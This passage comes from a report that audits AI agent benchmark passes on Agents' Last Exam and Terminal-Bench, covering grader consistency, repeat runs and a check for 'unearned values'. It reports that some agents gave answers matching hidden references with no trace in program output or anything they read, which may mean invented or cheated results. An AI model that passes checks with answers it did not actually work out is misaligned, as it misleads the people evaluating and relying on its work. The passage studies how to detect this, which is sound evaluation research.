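The other 23 failed the second time. This is surprising because the graders always gave the same verdict when the researchers reran them five times on the same files. Some of the original passes may have been wrong, but an incomplete set of saved files or a difference between the machines could also explain the change.

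The check on values looks for answers that match the hidden reference but don't appear in any program output or anything the agent read. The researchers reviewed all 63 runs by Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol that failed for unearned values, and agreed with every verdict. But a model can work out a value in its reasoning without running code, so a missing trace doesn't prove cheating. The check can also miss invented values. When the researchers planted correct answers in the output, the check caught 36 of the 38 that had no source but only 2 of the 45 that code had written.

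Five repeats are also too few to settle how consistent an agent is. In one set of runs, Sonnet's results changed category on 25% of 87 tasks, but in a separate set they changed on 46% of 50 tasks drawn at random from those 87. The first set is still informative, because Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

The rule for repeats is also incomplete, because it requires the five new runs to agree with each other but not with the recorded one. Gemini scored zero in all five new runs of the task that gave it its only remaining pass. Requiring agreement with the recorded run would therefore leave 18 passes instead of 19.

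Without the two checks that use a model judge, re-grading and repeats leave 34 of the 84 passes (40%). On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) met all four conditions, and inconsistent results were the most common problem.

Sediqin and colleagues later tested three newer models on Agents' Last Exam: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Ten of the three models' 49 recorded passes met all four conditions, about the same share as before. Opus 5.5 had unearned values in 6% of its runs, the lowest rate of the eight models, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes failed the test of repeated runs.
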